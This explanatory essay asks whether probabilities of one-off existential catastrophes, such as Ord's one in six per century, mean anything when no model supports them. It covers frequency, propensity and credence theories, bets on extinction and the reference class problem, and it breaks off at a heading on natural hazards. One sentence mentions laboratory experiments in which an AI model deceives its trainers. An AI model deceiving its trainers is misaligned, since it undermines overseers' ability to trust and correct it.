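# Are probabilities of one-off existential catastrophes meaningful when no model stands behind them?

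## What are the century-scale risk numbers, and where do they come from?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Since the 1990s, several philosophers and scientists have published a probability of such a catastrophe within the next century or few centuries. The best-known figure comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance at one in six over the next hundred years. A headline estimate is a single published number, like Ord's, for the total risk over a long period.

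Headline estimates of century-scale risk are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). They can't be calculated from past frequencies, because humanity has never died out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which gave the field its vocabulary, defined the probability of a risk as the "best current subjective estimate" of it. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because people had to decide based on what they knew then, and on that knowledge the chance was not zero.

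Most headline estimates are also unmodelled. The people who make them weigh up what they know and name a figure, without stating a calculation that leads from the evidence to the number. People have long disputed whether such figures mean anything.

### Five estimates of different events

In *The end is nigh*, published in February 1996, the philosopher John Leslie considered nuclear war, engineered disease, ozone loss, runaway warming and some more exotic hazards, and at first put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate". He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument. The argument starts from the claim that roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, people living now have a fairly ordinary place in the sequence of human births, but if it lasts for millions of years, they belong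 to a tiny and very early minority. A hypothesis gains weight when it makes our observations less surprising, so the argument favors early extinction. Bostrom thinks the argument does not apply to our actual situation. In his book of the same year, *The End of the World*, Leslie put the chance of avoiding extinction over those five centuries at perhaps 70%, which implies a risk of about 30%.

Bostrom gave his own figure in 2002, writing that to set the probability of existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time period. He also defined existential disaster much more broadly than Leslie did, including futures in which people survive but never develop advanced technology, and futures in which a civilisation transformed by technology achieves only a small part of what it could have. Bostrom described a way to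 calculate the total, which was to list the ways things could fail, give each a probability and add them up. He ranked the hazards but published no probabilities for them, and he offered the 25% as his "subjective opinion" on the balance of evidence.

The cosmologist Martin Rees followed in 2003 with *Our Final Century*, which gave "our present civilisation on earth" no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the century. The former diplomat Crispin Tickell doubted this in his review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, because he had more faith in human ingenuity. Interviewed for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees explained that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. His figure is therefore not a forecast of extinction, though readers often take it as one. Humanity might recover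 from such a setback, in which case it would not be an existential catastrophe.

At a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008, participants gave their "best guess" at the chance of various disasters before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The median answer for human extinction from any cause was 19%. The medians for extinction from a single cause ranged from 5% each for superintelligent AI and for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology to 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. The survey was informal, cognitive biases had probably affected the answers, and the medians left out people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant zero.

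Ord's one in six is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the hundred years to around 2120. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape.

Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, collected these and many other figures in a database. To compare them, Aird (2020) converted each probability $p$ over $n$ years into a rate per century. If the yearly risk is constant, that rate is $1-(1-p)^{100/n}$. Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes about 7% per century, and his earlier 40% would become about 10%.

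| Estimate | Event | Period | Figure | Per century, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 (book) | Human extinction | 500 years | About 30% | 6.9% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | None given | At least 25% | Cannot be converted |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | To the end of the century | At least 50% | 51% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction | Before 2100 | 19% (median) | 20.5% |
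| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About one in six | 17% |

The conversion corrects only for the length of the period. It assumes that the danger is the same every year, which is doubtful if, as Bostrom argues, most of it comes from technologies that people have yet to build. It also doesn't account for estimates being about different events. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so anyone who gives extinction 19% must give existential catastrophe at least 19% over the same period. The 2008 median is therefore further from Ord's figure than it looks. Rees's 50% is compatible with almost any credence in extinction, including a very small one.

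People often leave out these differences when they cite the numbers. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) notes that the case for reducing existential risk often rests on alarmingly high estimates, and cites Ord, Rees and the Oxford survey as examples. He labels the three events correctly, but gives Ord's deadline as 2100, which is earlier than Ord's own. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* states that it uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably.

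The five figures are also not independent. Bostrom produced one and helped run the survey behind another, and Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen or discussed each other's estimates. The database also contains much lower figures that attract less attention. The philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk in the 21st century at 1%. In mid-2019, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was a 1% chance that no humans would be alive in 2100, though the mean was 8%.

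### How Ord arrived at one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives a separate figure for each hazard, which is more detail than the others provide. He puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in ten for AI that is not aligned with human values, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, one in thirty for unforeseen dangers from human activity, and one in fifty for other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are at one in a thousand each. His figures for natural hazards are far lower, with supervolcanoes at one in ten thousand and asteroids at one in a million.

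These estimates add up to about 19%. If the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Both figures are close to one in six at the accuracy Ord intends, so the total follows from its parts. For natural hazards, Ord can argue from humanity's long record of surviving them. But the four largest items, which make up about 98% of the sum, have no comparable record, and one of them is by definition a category that nobody can describe.

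Ord outlines his reasoning for AI, which accounts for more than half of the total. He starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, that there is roughly an even chance of AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task within the century. His final figure of one in ten then implies about a one-in-five chance that such agents, once they exist, cause an existential catastrophe. He supports that step with arguments he concedes are far from watertight, and no formula converts them into one in five rather than one in three or one in fifty. The total also depends on a forecast of human behaviour, since Ord has already allowed for people taking these risks more seriously in future.

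He warns readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective", or as precise, because "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude". Each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for the total means a range of about 6% to 50%. As a commenter on Aird's essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* pointed out, being right to within a factor of three is nearly the same as having the right order of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between one power of ten and the next is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the lower one.

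Aird found even this surprisingly confident. He thought it might still be appropriate, after a decade of work, to be uncertain about the order of magnitude of such risks. He also could not tell which kinds of AI catastrophe Ord's largest estimate, one in ten, includes. He listed five kinds, among them a system that pursues its own goals, a system that faithfully serves a malicious owner, and a system that destabilises nuclear deterrence as a side effect.

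### How common such numbers are

Ord's reliance on judgement is common in the field. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. Of the 66 sources they counted, 45% relied at least in part on the opinion of the author or other people, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. These included every source that dealt with AI.

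The words "at least in part" matter because some of these sources combined opinion with other methods. The share also differs greatly by hazard. For eruptions and asteroid impacts, researchers can extrapolate from geological and astronomical records. The headline estimates rely far more on opinion. Beard and colleagues place the figures from Rees and from the *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, among individual opinions given "without reference to clear reasoning", and Bostrom's close by. They also describe Rees as estimating human extinction, which shows how easily even specialists misstate which event an estimate covers. The *Stern Review* assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, equivalent to 9.5% over a century, to decide how much weight to give to future people. Aird left that figure out of his database because nobody had meant it as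 an estimate.

Beard and colleagues accept the use of expert opinion, which many sciences rely on when data are scarce, but they complain that authors seldom explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, though both would take little effort. They also rate one person's unaided judgement poorly compared with more structured methods.

### The dispute, and three senses of “meaningful”

Critics make four objections to headline estimates. The first is that no model supports them. Reviewing Leslie's book in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell objected that Leslie had sidestepped the standard actuarial way of combining several risks of death and merely reported what he felt "inclined to say". The second is that the estimates have no reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose frequency could serve as a guide, because the most severe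 catastrophes have never happened before, as Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out. The third is that they have no track record, since nobody can check experts' accuracy on events without precedent. The fourth is that they are more precise than the evidence allows. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) says that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance that the world will soon end "has not a clue", whether or not it ends.

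Defenders have three replies. First, numbers are clearer than words, so readers can see how large an author thinks a risk is and where they disagree. Second, numbers are open to challenge, because a person who states a credence should give reasons for it, which others can dispute or update. Third, numbers help set priorities, because people need some idea of the relative sizes of risks to choose between hazards or to judge a technology that lowers one risk while raising another.

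James Fodor, a critic of *The Precipice*, wrote that nobody has enough information to make sensible quantitative estimates of these risks. He still put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure, to show how far he disagreed. He considered only one route to catastrophe, so the true gap may be smaller. His position is less inconsistent than it looks, because "meaningful" has at least three senses, and a number can be meaningful in one sense but not the others.

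A number can be meaningful in the sense that anyone who states it makes a definite claim. This requires a specified event, a specified period and an account of what it means to hold a credence of one in six in something that can happen only once. Bostrom's 25% falls short because it has no date, and it is not entirely clear which outcomes Ord's one in ten for AI covers. A number can also be meaningful in the sense that evidence supports it, so that a well-informed person would have reason to prefer it to a figure ten times smaller. A definite number may lack this support, since someone could draw a percentage from a hat and attach it to a clearly specified event. The four charges are mostly about support, while the replies about clarity and challenge are mostly about definiteness, which is one reason the two sides so often talk past each other.

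The remaining sense is usefulness, and how accurate a probability must be to be useful depends on the decision. Bostrom thought that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if its probability were only about 1%, because so much is at stake. Someone who accepts that argument and is deciding whether to study the subject hardly needs to know whether the probability is 1% or 25%. But the difference matters a great deal to someone dividing a fixed budget between pandemics and AI, who must at least rank the two risks correctly.

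## Can an event that happens at most once have a probability?

To judge whether one in six is the right probability for an existential catastrophe, we need to know what would make it right. Mathematicians agree on the rules that probabilities obey, such as that the probabilities of X and not-X add up to 1, but they have long disagreed about what probabilities measure. A probability could be the frequency of an outcome in a long series of trials, the physical tendency of a set-up to produce that outcome, or the strength of somebody's belief that it will happen. The choice matters here because humanity can die out only once.

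### Frequencies and propensities

The mathematician Richard von Mises set out the strictest frequency theory in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 lecture. He starts from a kollektiv, his term for an endless sequence of similar observations, such as throws of a die. As the sequence grows, the share of sixes settles towards a fixed value, which is the probability of a six. The share settles towards the same value in any subsequence a gambler might choose to bet on without knowing the next result, so no gambling system works. The probability belongs to the sequence, not to any one throw. Von Mises refused to apply his theory to whether Napoleon was a real person or a myth, because that is an isolated fact and not part of a series of uniform observations.

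An existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is isolated in the same way, but von Mises's ban also rules out probabilities for many ordinary events. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) pointed out that, on this definition, asking for the probability that a particular Mr Smith, aged 40, will live to 41 is meaningless. Von Mises accepted this and called such talk "utter nonsense" in a passage that the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe quotes. A critic who dismisses Ord's figure on these grounds must also dismiss a doctor's prognosis for one patient and the chance of rain tomorrow.

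Von Mises also argued that Mr Smith belongs to the groups of English men, English people and Europeans, which all have different death rates. Broad rightly thought this was a separate point. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that it is a problem for every interpretation of probability.

Von Mises did not mind people calling single events probable in everyday speech. He compared the word "probable" to "energy", which has one meaning in physics and looser ones elsewhere. His view implies that a one in six chance of existential catastrophe is not a probability in his theory's sense, but it could still be a sensible quantity of another kind.

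The mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued in *On the Probability Concept* (1933) that limiting frequencies fail as a guide to probability even when there are plenty of cases. Suppose that infant mortality keeps falling towards zero forever. The limiting frequency of infant deaths is then zero, but no insurer could use zero as the chance that a child born this year will die in infancy. The first million results of an infinite sequence have no effect on its limit, yet those are the results people care about.

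Karl Popper proposed his propensity theory in the 1950s partly so that single events could have objective probabilities. He imagined a long run of throws with a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The fair throws belong to a sequence in which the frequency of sixes is one in four, but each has a one-in-six chance of landing on six. Popper concluded that a probability is a property of the physical set-up that produces the result, even if that set-up operates only once.

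On Popper's view, an existential catastrophe could have an objective chance, or propensity, but nobody knows how to measure it. People learn a die's propensities by throwing it many times or examining its shape. The propensity for a catastrophe would depend on all of human society and on technologies that do not yet exist, and it would change whenever people changed their plans. Headline estimates are not really claims about propensities. In Bostrom's example of the first atomic bomb test, the propensity to ignite the atmosphere was zero, but a reasonable credence at the time was above zero.

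### Belief as a price

If headline estimates are credences, we need to explain what it means to believe something to degree one in six. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey did so in 1926, and de Finetti independently reached a similar answer. Both measured belief by what a person is willing to risk. Ramsey described a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but is not sure. He measured the traveller's doubt by how far he would walk across the fields to ask somebody.

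De Finetti used prices to measure credence. Suppose a ticket pays 100 lire if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 30 lire, and would accept proportional prices at larger or smaller stakes, that person's credence in the event is 0.30.

Some choices of these prices expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose she charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if X happens, and 80 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if X does not happen. If she sells both, she takes in 90 cents and pays out \$1, because exactly one ticket wins, so she loses 10 cents whether or not X happens. If her prices were 30 and 80 cents, an opponent could sell her both tickets for \$1.10, and she would again lose 10 cents. She avoids a sure loss only if the two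 prices add up to \$1.

De Finetti made the same argument about a match that a team could win, draw or lose. If tickets that pay 100 lire on each result are priced at 40, 20 and 30 lire, an opponent can buy all three for 90 lire and is certain to receive 100. From this he derived the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. Credences that are safe from every Dutch book are called coherent.

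The argument does not require X to be repeatable. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* explains that de Finetti doubted that any event is strictly repeatable, since nobody knows all the conditions under which a trial takes place.

Prices are an imperfect measure of belief because they also depend on how much the bettor wants the money. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this by starting from choices between actions. He proved that if a person's choices meet certain consistency conditions, they fit a single set of credences and a single scale of values. To separate credences from values, he assumed that a consequence is equally valuable whichever events occur. This assumption does little harm in a bet on a football match but fails completely in a bet on human extinction.

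### Bets that nobody can collect

The prices of bets on human extinction do not measure how likely people think it is. Consider a ticket that pays \$1 if humanity dies out by 2120. Nobody would be alive to cash it, so it is worth nothing to optimists and pessimists alike. A ticket that pays \$1 if humanity survives pays out whenever money is of any use, so it is worth as much as a certain \$1 on the same date. If buyers also pay for the tickets on that date, the prices are \$0 and \$1. These prices are coherent because they add up to \$1, but if they measured belief, everyone would have a credence of zero in extinction, including people who think it likely.

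A little algebra shows what has gone wrong. Let $p$ be a person's credence in an event, let $a$ be the value to that person of an extra dollar if the event happens, and let $b$ be its value if the event does not happen. The fair price of a \$1 ticket on the event is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the price is $p$, as de Finetti intended. If $a$ is zero, the price is zero whatever $p$ is.

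This difficulty is worst for extinction, which would leave no one to settle a bet. Survivors of a collapse could in principle settle their bets, though their money might be worthless and they could never be sure that the collapse was permanent.

One repair is to define credence without money. Imagine an urn of 600 balls, 100 of them red. A person's credence in an existential catastrophe is one in six if she is exactly as confident that it will happen as she is that a ball drawn at random will be red. If she thinks the catastrophe is less likely, she can imagine replacing red balls with black ones until the two outcomes seem equally likely. She must judge which outcome is more likely, not choose which one to win a prize on. If there were a prize, she should always choose the urn, because she might not survive a catastrophe to spend her winnings.

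This repair assumes that people understand what it means for one thing to be more likely than another, which Ramsey and de Finetti had hoped to explain through behaviour. That seems a minor drawback, since people make such comparisons all the time. The repair gives a statement like Ord's a definite meaning if the event and the period are clear. It does not guarantee that the person will settle on one exact number of red balls, or that she has any good reason for it.

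The other repair keeps the bet in money but pays one side in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought it fanciful that AI would end the world, paid \$100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned that it could. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back \$200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date.

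The odds implied by these terms depend on the interest rate. Over 13 years at a real interest rate of $r$ (the rate after inflation), \$100 grows to $100(1+r)^{13}$ dollars. A borrower who gives the end of the world a probability of $p$ expects to repay $200(1-p)$ dollars on average. The two amounts are equal when

$$p = 1-\frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

With no interest, the break-even credence is 50%. At 2% interest it is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is roughly zero, because \$100 would double in 13 years anyway. For this reason, Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

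If both men could borrow and lend at 2% and cared only about the expected amount of money, the bet would make sense for Yudkowsky if his credence was above 35% and for Caplan if his was below it. We therefore learn very little about Caplan's view from the bet. Someone who thought the world had a one-in-six chance of ending by 2030 could also have taken his side, and would have expected a real return of about 4% a year.

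In principle, a bet on different terms could measure a credence more precisely. At 2% interest, someone with a credence of one in six would break even on a repayment of \$155. But the method can't reliably distinguish between small probabilities. The break-even repayments for credences of 0.05% and 1% are only about \$1.25 apart, and changing the yearly interest rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point would have the same effect. Any doubt about whether the borrower would repay in 2030 could easily outweigh that difference. Readers raised both problems under Caplan's post. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky might default.

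Yudkowsky did not offer the bet as a measure of his beliefs either, and he stressed that it did not necessarily represent a strong view of his own. He explained in a comment that he had lost two much larger bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked, with some humour, to put Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival.

Nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan for nine years. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colburn then accepted \$250 in return for a promise to repay \$500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. Interest matters much less with under four years to run, and the break-even credence at a 2% interest rate is about 46%.

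Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Their failure to borrow is weak evidence about what they believe, because a person who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving also has, by her own estimate, a 50% chance of having to repay the debt. If she sets the money aside for repayment, she gains nothing by borrowing.

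### Is coherence enough?

A critic can accept that a credence in a one-off event is definite and still say that it has no connection with the world. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* makes this argument against P(doom), the common shorthand for a person's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Its example of a respectable probability comes from John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. If he had doubled the figure, anyone could have used the records to correct him.

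Cosmos Institute argues that nobody can correct a P(doom) in this way. One person can say 95% and another 50%, and both can be coherent. Someone can also raise their estimate from 5% to 7.5% by swapping one story about how AI might go wrong for another, without breaking any rule. The essay concludes that "a claim that can't be wrong about the world tells you nothing about it".

De Finetti would have agreed that coherence alone settles very little. He compared his theory to logic, which allows a person who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes to conclude that Socrates is a snake. The rules govern how beliefs fit together, and the person remains responsible for the beliefs. De Finetti later wrote that "probability does not exist". According to *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* (Costa, 2026), this sentence has caused more confusion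 than almost any other in the philosophy of probability. He meant that probabilities exist only in people's minds, but that does not make all opinions equally good.

Most philosophers who use credences therefore add requirements that tie them to evidence. One is the principal principle, which David Lewis formulated in 1980. Roughly, if you know the objective chance of an event and nothing else about how it will turn out, your credence should equal that chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and is still 90% confident of heads is making a mistake, even if her credences are coherent. Angelini (2016), setting out de Finetti's approach, similarly writes that if an event has an objective probability, only people whose credences match it judge correctly.

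If you don't know the chance of an event, you can average over the possibilities. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 20% should have a credence of 10.5% that the event will happen. Averaging is useful for asteroids because astronomical records and physics narrow down the possible chances. It helps much less with AI or engineered pandemics, because people have to judge how much weight each possible chance deserves, and they disagree about that as much as they do about the original question.

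People must also update their credences on new evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe 50% and another gives it 1%, and they agree that some discovery is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. After the discovery, their credences rise to 91% and 9%. After three independent discoveries of this strength, they are 99.9% and 91%. The starting points matter less as such evidence accumulates, as long as neither person began at exactly 0 or 1.

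With repeated events, agreement comes more easily still. Suppose two people are about to toss a bent coin, and one expects heads 50% of the time while the other expects heads 10% of the time. De Finetti showed that people who think the order of the tosses is irrelevant must learn from the frequencies as if the coin had an unknown fixed chance of landing heads. After seeing 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, both will expect heads about 30% of the time, unless one of them is very stubborn.

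Existential catastrophes provide no such series, and survival is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the risk is one in six per century, at a constant rate, humanity has a 98.2% chance of surviving any given decade. If the risk is one in 2,000 per century, the chance is 99.995%. A decade of survival therefore shifts the odds between these two hypotheses by less than 2%.

Experiments and accidents could be stronger evidence, but people disagree about how to read them. When researchers get an AI model to deceive its trainers in a laboratory, one person sees an early sign of disaster and another sees a fault that engineers will fix. Both can update correctly given their own assumptions and still disagree widely. Cosmos Institute is right that no established model connects such findings to a probability of extinction, but it goes too far in treating coherence as the only constraint.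 Someone who is 99% sure of extinction because of a horoscope is ignoring evidence that everyone shares, and other people can explain why that is unreasonable. It would be much harder to show that 15% is unreasonable and 2% is not.

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that a probability is not supposed to describe how much the speaker knows. Alexander admits that a 45% chance of people landing on Mars before 2050 can seem to come out of nowhere, whereas anyone can check the odds for an urn by drawing balls from it. But he gives heads 50% for a fair coin, for a coin with an unknown bias, and for a mysterious process whose two outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". He knows far more about the fair coin than about the mysterious process, and anyone who wants to know how much his number is based on can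 ask.

Alexander then turns to Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. When they give a presidential impeachment a 17% chance, the number is useful because events they give 17% happen about 17% of the time, the figure rises and falls with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who guessed. Alexander thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event happening. Anyone with a philosophical objection, he says, can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

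This works well for impeachments, because Samotsvety have made many other forecasts whose outcomes are known. It works as well for the 20% for AI only if skill at one kind of question carries over to the other. Cosmos Institute argues that good calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, not of any single estimate. It also rejects the change of name, arguing that people should stop using the number in expected-value calculations if it is a rough heuristic, and hold it to the standards for policy inputs if it is a serious one.

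Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That makes sense for the arbitrarily labelled process, where swapping the labels would change nothing. But someone equally ignorant could divide the future into extinction, collapse and neither, and give each a probability of one third. This matters little, because Alexander adds that nobody is that ignorant. Everyone knows, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

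The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent critics of the numbers, write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they "largely agree" with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They call their objection empirical and direct it at the use of the numbers in public policy. In their view, a subjective estimate still needs support from past cases or a reliable theory, and calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid saying what that support is.

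## Which past events can an unprecedented catastrophe be compared with?

Anyone who wants to support a risk estimate with past cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor demand, must first decide which cases to use. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called it the problem of the reference class. Reichenbach explained that to find the probability of a single event, we must assign it to a class of events and look up how often the outcome occurs in that class. But every event, like the death of von Mises's Mr Smith, belongs to many classes, and the outcome is more common in some than in others.

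*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with an old puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only 10 paid. Ten of the thousand were former Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three were Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 33% if we go by the Canadians and 10% if we go by the scouts.

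When two classes conflict, Reichenbach advised finding out more about the cases that belong to both. We can do that in this version of the puzzle, although Roth and Tolbert do not mention it. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid, so we must have counted somebody twice. Only Alfred is both a scout and a Canadian, so he paid. Nobody can settle the risk of human extinction in this way. Biologists know how often species die out, and historians know how often new technologies cause disasters, but humans are the only known species with advanced technology, and we do not yet know what will happen to us.

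Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) why the reference class problem affects more than frequency theories. People who treat probabilities as credences can avoid it by allowing any coherent set of beliefs, but then their theory gives no real guidance about what to believe or do. If they add that credences should match known frequencies, they must say which frequencies, and in Alfred's case there are three to choose from.

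Hájek separates the question of which number is an event's true probability from the question of which number we should use. He thinks he can dissolve the question about the true probability. Textbooks usually define the probability of $A$ given $B$ in terms of two unconditional probabilities:

$$P(A \mid B)=\frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}.$$

Hájek proposes to treat conditional probability as basic instead. John Smith then has one probability of living to 61 given that he is an Englishman of 50, and another given that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. These probabilities do not conflict, and neither is *the* probability that he will live to 61.

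But Hájek concedes that this does not settle which number to use. An insurer still has to charge John Smith a single price. Similarly, extinction this century could have one probability given that we are a mammal species and another given that we have nuclear weapons, and anyone who publishes a single estimate has to choose between such descriptions. Cosmos Institute applies the argument to extinction caused by AI, which could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and Cosmos Institute finds no principled way to choose between them.

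### Why repetition helps

Some researchers think this difficulty is much smaller. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, even writes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, in which somebody chooses which features of a situation to consider and a rule turns those features into a number. This is true even of roulette. We give each number on the wheel the same chance because we ignore the speed of the ball, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better than equal chances do.

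If there is no true probability to find, we can choose whichever method works best for the events we care about. Höltgen's test is calibration. A method is calibrated on a set of events if its probabilities add up to the number of events that happen:

$$\sum p_i=\sum y_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A life insurer needs calibration on its customers and a cancer clinic needs it on its patients. They can give the same woman different probabilities of dying within ten years, and both can be doing their jobs well.

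This works for insurers and clinics because they make thousands of predictions. For a single event, each sum has only one term, so only a probability of 0 or 1 can pass the test. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for on a few very grave decisions, and suggests that people should be more risk-averse when making them. A method that has worked well before still gives us some reason to trust its next prediction, but only if its record covers similar events. Headline estimates do not come from methods with such a record.

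Roth and Tolbert reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a hospital has two computer models that predict which patients will need to return, and for 2,000 patients one model gives a probability of 10% and the other 30%. The hospital can treat these patients as a new reference class and wait. If 600 of them return, the first model was wrong about this group, and its designers can correct it. Two models therefore cannot both fit the data if they disagree widely about many people. A single patient can still have two equally well supported probabilities, as Roth and Tolbert stress, and so can humanity, because it is also a single case.

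### One rule, two answers

The choice of reference class can make an enormous difference. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event that has not happened so far. Let $p$ be the unknown chance of the event in each period, and suppose that before we have any evidence, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of getting through $n$ periods without the event is then

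$$\int_0^1(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The probability of getting through $n+m$ periods is $1/(n+m+1)$. If the first $n$ periods have already passed safely, we divide the second probability by the first, and find that the next $m$ periods will also be safe with probability $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. The chance of at least one event in those $m$ periods is therefore

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. With $n=3{,}000$ and $m=1$, the chance of extinction in the next century is 1/3,002, or about 0.03%. If we instead start counting in 1945, when people first built nuclear weapons, and measure in years, then $n=81$ and $m=100$. The chance is then 100/182, or about 55%, roughly 1,650 times higher.

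Both calculations apply the same rule to accurate records that contain no extinctions. If the danger has been the same all along, we should use the longer record, because it includes everything in the shorter one and more. If nuclear weapons and other new technologies changed the danger, we can learn very little about it from the years before 1945, just as an insurer can learn little about how someone drives from her years as a pedestrian. Humanity survived both before and after 1945, so we can't tell from survival alone whether the danger changed. We have to judge that from what we know about weapons, biology and politics.

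The choice of 1945 is also arbitrary. Someone worried about AI could instead start counting on the day the first dangerous system appears. On that day, the rule would give a 99% chance of extinction within a century, which almost nobody would believe. The number is so high because Laplace's starting assumption implies a 50% chance of extinction in the first year, and it takes a record much longer than 81 years to make that assumption unimportant. If we count the period since 1945 as 0.81 centuries instead of 81 years, the answer falls from 55% to 36%. If we keep to years but use another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to values of $p$ close to 0 or 1, the answer is 33%.

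So the 55% depends heavily on the starting assumption. Eight decades of survival, like a single decade, are weak evidence, because humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving them even if the risk had been a constant one in six per century.

We can learn more from a short record by counting near misses as well as disasters. Beard and colleagues mention that Gordon Woo argues for this because very rare events are likely to be underrepresented in historical data. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) uses documented close calls to estimate that a civilisation that keeps its nuclear forces on high alert has a roughly 0.1% to 1% chance of destroying itself each year, or about 10% to 63% per century. The danger seems to have fallen since the Cold War, but so few years have passed that the present risk remains very uncertain. Including near misses makes the reference class larger,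 but somebody then has to judge how close each one came to war.

### Natural hazards

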